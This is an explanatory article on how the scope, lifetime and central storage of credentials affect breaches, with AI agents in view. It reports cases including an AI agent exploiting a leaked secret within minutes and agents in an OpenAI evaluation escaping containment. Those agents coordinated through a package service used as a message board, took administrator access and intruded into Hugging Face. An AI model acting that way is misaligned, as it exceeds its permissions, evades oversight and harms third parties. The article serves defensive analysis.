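
If the invented repair agent's one-hour token also let its holder register a new access key for the repository, a thief could register one before the token expired and keep access until someone found and revoked the key.

Something similar happened to a company whose breach Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated the case in 2025. It started with the poisoned Nx package behind the s1ngularity attack, and continued with a group that Google calls UNC6426:

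1. **Developer's token.** An employee's code editor updated an Nx plugin, and the malware it contained stole the employee's GitHub token.
2. **Service account.** Two days later, UNC6426 was searching the company's GitHub projects with a tool that extracts secrets from build systems. It obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account.
3. **Temporary cloud tokens.** The company's build system could exchange its identity for temporary AWS tokens. Through the service account, UNC6426 obtained such tokens for a role that deployed infrastructure.
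4. **Administrator role.** That role could create other roles, so the group created one with full administrator rights.

All of this took less than 72 hours. The group then copied data, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private repositories public. The company noticed three days after the initial theft and removed the group's access.

At the third step, the company was following identity specialists' advice by keeping no permanent AWS key in its build system, only a workload identity and short-lived tokens. Google considers this arrangement secure in principle and blames the role, which allowed far more than deployment required. The tokens' short lifetime didn't matter, because the group used them to create something that didn't expire.

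A permission ceiling could have prevented the last step if it also applied to any role the deployment role created. Google suggests allowing the deployment role only to update existing infrastructure, and requiring a second approval or a limited time window for creating roles. It judges that this would have significantly delayed or blocked the group. It also thinks a GitHub token limited to particular repositories would have restricted the group's movements from the start. Google sells products for these purposes, but its advice is more convincing than a vendor's general warning because it addresses specific permissions that an intruder used.

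A shorter lifetime for the developer's token might also have helped. A token valid for one day would have expired before UNC6426 started its search, but it would not have prevented all misuse, because someone used the token on the day of the theft.

### Five minutes from search to stolen data

Attackers with AI agents can move much faster than UNC6426 did. ARTEX, an open-source tool that appeared on GitHub in July 2026, tests a system's security by attacking it. The user sets a goal, and agents plan and carry out the steps. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it to speed up their work, including Salt Typhoon, which spied on American telecommunications companies.

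Microsoft disclosed the fastest case in early November. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an agent searched public code on GitHub and found a client secret, the password with which an application logs in to Microsoft's identity service. The agent logged in as that application and, five minutes after the search began, was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing credentials. A batch of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but it succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later.

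Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. It is also uncertain whether the agent used ARTEX, though this doesn't change how fast a defender has to act. Help Net Security places the case in an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes it to agentic software in general.

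It does matter that the clock started with the search, not with the leak. The secret may have been public for years by then. Whether expiry protects a credential depends on the whole delay between the leak and its first use. Suppose that a credential with lifetime *L* leaks at a random moment in its life, and that a thief first uses it after a delay *d*. The chance that it still works is

*P* = 1 − *d*/*L* if *d* < *L*, and 0 otherwise

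The table applies this to three delays. Five minutes stands for an agent that happens to search just as the secret appears. Two days is how long UNC6426 took to start its search. A month is roughly the gap between the theft of secrets and their apparent reuse in a 2026 attack on Microsoft. In TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026), researchers report that someone apparently used the stolen secrets, which Microsoft had not replaced, to compromise 73 of its repositories.

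| Lifetime | Used after 5 minutes | Used after 2 days | Used after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 days | over 99.9% | 98% | 67% |

Shortening a token's life from 90 days to one hour makes almost no difference against the fastest thieves but is decisive against slower ones. This result comes from a model that assumes the thief cannot renew the credential, so it applies much better to someone who finds a secret in old code than to an intruder who is still inside a system.

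Most leaked secrets seem to be long-lived. Cybernews' *Hackers have it too easy* reports that Truffle Security searched 58 billion files from GitHub and found 543,699 credentials that still worked. Half of them had been public for more than two years and would have expired long ago under any of the lifetimes in the table.

The search also provides weak evidence that automatic controls work. It found only 260 working GitHub tokens, but 51,067 working MongoDB database logins. GitHub blocks many access tokens when developers try to publish them, but by default it doesn't detect database logins. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because nobody knows how many of each kind developers originally leaked.

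Agents reduce the time a leaked secret stays unnoticed. The security company GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave the repository to an agent built on ARTEX, which had no special tool for finding secrets. In every run where it investigated, the agent found eight of the nine, including one that the developer had deleted in the next change. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions didn't mention credentials. The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test measures only discovery. If more attackers run such searches continuously, more leaks will belong in the table's first column.

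### Revoking credentials in time

Owners can revoke a credential before it expires, but people rarely react within five minutes. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This would have been too slow for the Key Vault theft, but it can be fast enough for a long attack. OpenAI claims that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

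An alert also achieves nothing if the person who receives it doesn't act. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual scanning of its network. Staff traced it to the evaluation and found the agents were using the package service as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the run.

Revoking a stolen token can now also trigger further damage. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes malware that the criminal group TeamPCP used to steal developers' credentials. Some later versions came with programs that destroyed data when the victim revoked a token. An expiring token might set off the same program, depending on how it checks whether the token still works. A defender who suspects such malware therefore has to isolate the infected machine first, which delays revocation.

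A credential's scope limits an attack even when nobody has noticed it. When Kubernetes refused the agent's request for secrets, neither company knew that an intrusion was under way. For attacks that take minutes, limits the operator set in advance provide most of the protection.

### Capable agents or broad credentials

The intrusion can be read as proof of Anthropic's objection that a narrow token depends on a guess about the model, or as a case where there were almost no narrow scopes to bypass.

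OpenAI's package credential illustrates Anthropic's objection well. It was meant for downloading software, but agents used it to communicate and then to gain administrator access, partly because they had run out of other options. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A limited credential may be harmless until the agent using it gets stuck and starts trying everything it can reach.

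The agents also combined small weaknesses that nobody had considered together. OpenAI warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attacks that people wouldn't see by assessing each weakness separately. Willison (2026) calls the attack very sophisticated in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a note on Hugging Face's timeline.

However, much of that sophistication went into getting out of OpenAI's environment and onto Hugging Face's machines. After that, the agents mostly used credentials as their owners had set them up. Reading a secret that the worker's token could open took no ingenuity, and they got 136 keys from one secret object. In the branch where the credentials were narrow, the agent got no further with them.

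The other cases support this second reading. Google mentions AI in the UNC6426 breach only as a tool the malware used to look for files on the developer's computer, and the group still became an administrator in three days. Microsoft found that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

Broad credentials also turn up outside known breaches. ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* describes a credential that the UK's Planning Inspectorate had left in public code for 18 months. It was meant for a single integration but gave read and write access to the organisation's entire Microsoft 365 system. The Inspectorate fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the researcher's report and found no breach.

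The evidence for both readings has gaps. GitGuardian points out that the published accounts omit how long the stolen credentials had been valid and what scope Hugging Face had intended for them. The incident would support Anthropic's reading if Hugging Face chose the scope carefully and the agents got around it, but not if the scope was broad by mistake. The best comparison would be the same agents attacking a company that used narrow credentials throughout, and none of these incidents is close to that.

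On balance, broad access explains most of what happened at Hugging Face and nearly all of what happened to Google's client. Anthropic's objection applies more to the events at OpenAI, where the agents became administrators by exploiting mistakes in the software meant to enforce the limits. That doesn't favour a credential proxy, because a proxy is also software and can have mistakes of its own. Docker's proxy sent keys to servers that the user had never approved. An operator who expects agents to find such mistakes has a reason to use both methods, so that agents would need to exploit more than one.

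If the second reading is right, organisations can do a lot without new technology, mainly by removing access that nobody needs. If the first is right, removing that access still helps, but it will help less as models improve, and operators will have to reconsider the remaining permissions with each new model. The difference matters most for permissions an agent can't do without, such as the repair agent's write access to its repository.

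### What the companies changed

OpenAI mostly based its remedies on the assumption that agents will find flaws nobody knows about. After discovering the intrusion, it cut its research containers off from the package service and later removed the service from that environment. It required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine and at first blocked all their outgoing network access. It plans to add two independent layers of network controls for risky workloads, which those workloads should be unable to change.

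OpenAI says least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain vital, but the plan covers isolation and monitoring in much more depth than the scope or lifetime of credentials. That emphasis is understandable where agents need little outside access, but it would be a poor model for a company whose agents work with customer records and cloud accounts all day.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The company reported that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It had also closed the flaws the agents used to enter, rebuilt the compromised machines and introduced stricter rules for what may run in its clusters. The disclosure doesn't mention narrower permissions for the new credentials, so they may open the same systems as the old ones.

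Microsoft's guidance, as summarised by Infobae, is the closest to what the identity specialists propose. Microsoft advises companies to move applications to managed identities, a form of workload identity that leaves developers with no secret to store or leak. For applications that can't switch yet, it recommends replacing secrets regularly, limiting how long they last and granting each application only the access its task requires. An application with these limits could still have leaked its client secret, but the agent that found the secret could not have used it to read a vault the application didn't need.

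Microsoft also recommends planting honeytokens, fake credentials that give no access and raise an alarm when someone tries them, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*. Honeytokens work well against fast attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre observes that agentic attack tools are easy to detect because they interact with almost everything they find, though it expects this may change once someone builds stealthy ones. An agent that tested credentials more cautiously would set off fewer alarms but need more time, which would make short credential lifetimes a better defence.

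## Whether a central credential store lowers or concentrates the risk

A credential kept out of the execution environment has to be stored somewhere else, often in a vault or proxy that serves many agents and sometimes many companies. One break-in there can expose all their credentials. Since August 2025, attackers have stolen customers' access tokens from at least three companies that stored them centrally. None of the three ran a dedicated vault for AI agents, but each held tokens for many organisations, as such a vault does.

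### Salesloft Drift

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It connects to systems such as Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records. Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections, including refresh tokens, in its own environment on Amazon's cloud.

Salesloft traced the attack to its GitHub account in a security notice on its *Trust Center*. An intruder had access to the account from March to June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got in or why the tokens were there. The security company SpecterOps believes that keys in Salesloft's code gave access to the cloud environment, though it acknowledges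 in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) that parts of its account are speculation.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August. The tokens gave access to support cases, user lists, customer accounts and sales opportunities. The attacker then searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake, which customers had left in their records. One stolen token could therefore give the attacker access to systems that had no connection to Drift.

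The tokens for Drift's email feature did less damage because each one worked only for an account that someone had connected to Drift. The attacker used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts, but couldn't read the mail of other employees at the same company.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. The true number is probably between the two, since some affected companies may not have said so publicly and others may have had tokens stolen but no data.

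On 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft initially told customers without a Salesforce connection that the attack didn't affect them, but on 28 August Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens itself by replacing the central keys that Drift used for those connections. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the service that had issued it.

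### Context.ai and Vercel

Context.ai offered a workspace where AI agents made documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Users could also let the agents act in other applications, and Context.ai held OAuth tokens to make this possible. Trend Micro dates the start of the attack to about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai.

In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut the environment down, which did not revoke any tokens already copied from it. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company learned only in April, after receiving information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens as well.

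Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was not a Context.ai customer. But at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings permitted. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment where they could decrypt customers' environment variables.

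Those variables were a second central store. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents people from reading its value later. The attacker decrypted variables that were not marked sensitive, where many customers keep API keys and database passwords. A token that one employee had given to a document tool therefore exposed the credentials of other companies, which may not have known about the tool.

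Vercel estimates that the attack on Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. It does not say how many of its own customers were affected, only that they were a "limited subset", to which it later added a few more accounts. It told customers to replace every credential they had not marked as sensitive, and warned that deleting a project would not help because the stolen credentials might still work elsewhere. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

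Both companies stored tokens that gave broad access and outlasted any single task. An agent platform that stores each customer's refresh tokens would give a thief much the same opportunity, even if its agents could never read them.

### A vault that its operator can't open

1Password makes a password manager and now markets a service for AI agents. In November 2026 an attacker got into its systems, but 1Password says the attacker did not get into customers' vaults. PCQuest's *1Password breach* described the incident as a failure of the software supply chain, not of the vault.

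1Password (2026) reports that on 19 November it began investigating signs that someone had taken over an employee's GitHub account. The attacker used the account to read source code and push malicious code to backend services, and that code then downloaded customers' names, email addresses and other account data. Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026) reports that the attacker also got into the system that builds and releases 1Password's software. 1Password replaced the infrastructure secrets stored there.

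In a passage quoted in ITPro's *1Password breach*, 1Password attributes the vaults' safety to its design, in which customers' secrets are encrypted with keys that only the customers hold. An intruder who copies the vaults from the servers therefore gets only encrypted data. But as PCQuest notes, encryption protects a secret only as long as the software that handles it is sound. Someone who could tamper with 1Password's apps or website might capture passwords and keys as customers enter them. In the November attack, the intruder copied some tokens from invitation and account recovery emails, but these work only with a company login or a code sent by email. 1Password found no sign that anyone had used them to take over an account.

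These findings come from 1Password itself. On 30 November its investigation was ongoing, and it had not disclosed how many people were affected or how the attacker got the GitHub account, according to *The breach of 1Password's backend systems and the account data taken* (2026). 1Password's design makes its claim about the vaults plausible, but the investigators could still find something new.

Encrypting a vault also doesn't protect it equally well in every product. In 2022, attackers stole the customer vaults of LastPass, a competing password manager. They could then guess weak master passwords on their own computers, and researchers have linked the results to thefts of more than $150 million, according to The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach*. An ordinary 1Password account also needs a random 128-bit key. If a customer's password is one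 of about a billion likely choices, or 2³⁰, a thief with a copied vault would have to search

2³⁰ × 2¹²⁸ = 2¹⁵⁸ combinations,

which no computer could do.

A credential proxy can't fully copy this design. A person opens a password vault on their own device, so the company's servers never need the key, but a proxy has to add a readable token to an agent's request. Something outside the sandbox must therefore be able to decrypt the token. If an attacker pushed malicious code to the proxy, as happened to 1Password's backend services, the code could read each token as the proxy used it.

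A customer can get closer to 1Password's protection by running its own proxy and letting the vendor store only encrypted credentials. A break-in at the vendor would then expose no readable credentials, unless the attacker could also change the software the customer runs. But the customer would have to secure and update the proxy.

### Many small thefts or one large one

People who favour a central store argue that a company can protect one well-run service much better than secrets scattered across laptops, build systems and containers. The company then has one system to patch, audit and monitor, and it knows which credentials exist. The healthcare company Maiti described had to search all nine machines to find out where its keys were. Scattered secrets also stay valid for years because nobody remembers them, as Truffle Security's search of GitHub showed.

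The Drift case supports the claim that central credentials are easier to revoke. Salesloft could revoke all its customers' OAuth tokens at once, while customers with API keys had to revoke those themselves. But central revocation only helps once the operator knows about the theft, and Salesloft revoked the tokens after the attacker had been exporting data for days.

Critics reply that the concentration that provides this convenience also makes the theft so large. SpecterOps applies the clean source principle, under which everything a system depends on for its security must be as trustworthy as the system itself. A company that connected Drift to Salesforce made the security of its customer records depend on Salesloft's cloud environment, which depended on a GitHub account. Most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved application. SpecterOps sells software that maps such connections,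 but the chain it describes largely matches Salesloft's own account.

Arcade, which sells access tools for agents, blames the Context.ai breach on storing long-lived, broad tokens on a server, which turns the server into a "high-value token vault". In June 2026, attackers breached a similar store at Klue, a market intelligence service that held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. They got in with a credential Klue had created for a limited pilot project in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through Klue supply chain attack* (2026). The affected companies included LastPass and several security vendors, so even customers with considerable expertise had relied on the store.

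In a simple model, *n* companies can either keep their own tokens, each with a chance *p* of losing them in any year, or share one service that has a chance *q* of losing all their tokens in any year. On average, *np* companies a year lose their tokens if they store them separately, and *nq* if they share the service. Fewer companies therefore lose their tokens on average with the shared service whenever *q* is smaller than *p*.

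Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each of 700 companies has a 5% chance (*p*) of losing its tokens in a given year if it stores them separately, and that a shared service has a 1% chance (*q*) of losing them all. With separate storage, about 35 companies lose their tokens in a typical year. With the shared service, the average falls to seven a year, but all 700 companies lose their tokens together in one year out of 100, on average, and none do in the other years.

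Both sides can be right, because the defenders are talking about the average loss and the critics about the loss in a bad year. The critics also argue that *q* may grow with *n*. An attacker will spend months on a service that holds tokens for 700 companies, as the attacker in Salesloft's GitHub account apparently did, but not on most of those companies individually. Nobody has good figures for *p* or *q*. The breaches of Drift, Context.ai and Klue show how large the loss can be, but not how often such breaches happen, because there is no count of similar services that have not been breached.

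A central store is probably still safer for a company that would otherwise leave keys in `.env` files. The argument is weaker for a company that already manages its credentials well and would be handing them to an outside service with many other customers.

### Dividing the store

An operator can limit the size of a theft while keeping the benefits of a central service by dividing the store into separate vaults. If the service in the example had 70 vaults with ten customers each, and each vault had an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year, an average of seven companies a year would still lose their tokens. The chance of at least one break-in in a year would rise to about 50% (1 − 0.99⁷⁰), but each break-in would affect ten companies instead of 700.

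An individual customer gains less from this than the totals suggest. Its chance of losing its tokens stays at 1%, unless attackers lose interest because each vault contains less. A customer gains more by dividing its own credentials, for example by team, because a thief who opens one team's vault gets only some of the customer's credentials.

The calculation also assumes that the vaults fail independently. If one administrator account can open all 70, or one GitHub account can change the code that runs them, a single theft still exposes everything. Each vault therefore needs its own encryption key and its own identity with permission to use that key, and no account in everyday use should be able to open several. For software releases, PCQuest recommends restricting who can deploy code, signing the finished software and isolating the systems that build it. Requiring a second person to approve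 changes to the proxy would also help, because a single hijacked account couldn't change it alone.

The Drift breach offers some evidence that such divisions work. Salesloft's main product ran in a separate environment. Mandiant, which investigated the breach, verified the technical separation and found no sign of anything beyond limited reconnaissance there, even though the attacker had got in through Salesloft's GitHub account. Context.ai goes further with its current product for companies, which runs in each customer's own environment. Context.ai says the breach did not affect that product.

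Anthropic's customers can apply the same idea on a small scale by creating a vault for each team and naming only that vault when they start a session, which limits the session to that team's credentials. If an attacker broke into the vault service itself, the number of credentials exposed would depend on how Anthropic separates the vaults internally.

Dividing the store reduces how many credentials a thief gets at once. Other designs reduce what each stolen record is worth:

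- **Issuing credentials on demand.** The store keeps no finished tokens and obtains one for each task, for example through token exchange, so someone who copies its database finds few usable credentials. But the store still needs some authority to obtain tokens, and a thief who gets that authority can make new ones, as OpenAI's agents did with stolen signing keys.
- **Keeping keys in hardware.** This protects signing keys well, because an intruder can use the key but can't take it away. It works less well for bearer tokens, because the hardware has to hand the decrypted token to the proxy, where the intruder can copy it.
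- **Running the proxy away from the agent's host.** As in Anthropic's hosted service, code that escapes from the sandbox then still hasn't reached the credentials. This would not have prevented the theft at Drift, where the attacker entered through the operator's own systems.

Services that accept the tokens can also reduce the risk by restricting which addresses can use them. According to Salesloft, all legitimate Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses, while the attacker used anonymising networks and rented servers. A customer that had accepted Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses would have blocked the attacker's requests. The attacker might then have sent requests from inside Drift's environment, but would have had to stay there and risk discovery. Clari, which now shares a trust page with Salesloft, recommends such restrictions to its own customers.

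The table compares what an intruder gets from each type of store.

| Store | Intruder copies the stored data and any keys kept with it | Intruder controls the running proxy |
|---|---|---|
| One vault with static tokens | Every customer's tokens, usable until someone revokes them | The same |
| Separate vaults with separate keys and identities | The tokens in one vault | The tokens in the vaults that this proxy can open |
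| Store that issues short-lived tokens | Any authority to issue tokens that the store keeps with its data | New tokens until the operator removes the intruder |
| Store with its keys in hardware | Encrypted data | Use of the keys, and copies of any tokens the hardware decrypts |

All the entries in the right-hand column depend on what the proxy is allowed to obtain. If it can get an administrator's token for every customer, short lifetimes and hardware only limit how long an intruder can use that access. Hugging Face's shared connector credential likewise caused so much harm because it also opened systems that the program using it didn't need. So an operator who keeps all credentials out of the sandbox still has to limit what each one can access and separate them by customer, team or task, as the identity specialists recommend for credentials inside it.

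A vault can undo this separation. Suppose the organisation using the invented repair agent has replaced its broad token with 40 narrow ones, one for each repository, and stores them all in one vault. A malicious package in the sandbox can use at most one of them, but an intruder in the vault can access all 40 repositories, just as with the broad token.

If the organisation has four teams with ten repositories each, it can give every team its own vault and proxy, so an intruder in one team's vault or proxy can reach ten repositories instead of 40. It can also stop storing tokens and have each proxy request them from the code host when a repair starts. Each team then needs its own key to authorise those requests, because a shared key could be used to obtain tokens for all 40 repositories. If each team's key is kept in hardware, an intruder who controls one proxy can obtain tokens for that team's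 repositories only until the organisation shuts the intruder out, and can use those tokens only until they expire.

This arrangement requires four sets of keys, permissions and logs, which may be more than a small organisation can maintain for ten-minute repairs on 40 repositories. A neglected vault is also dangerous. When a team disbands, someone has to delete its vault and revoke its key, or the organisation will be left with the kind of forgotten credential that let the attackers into Klue.
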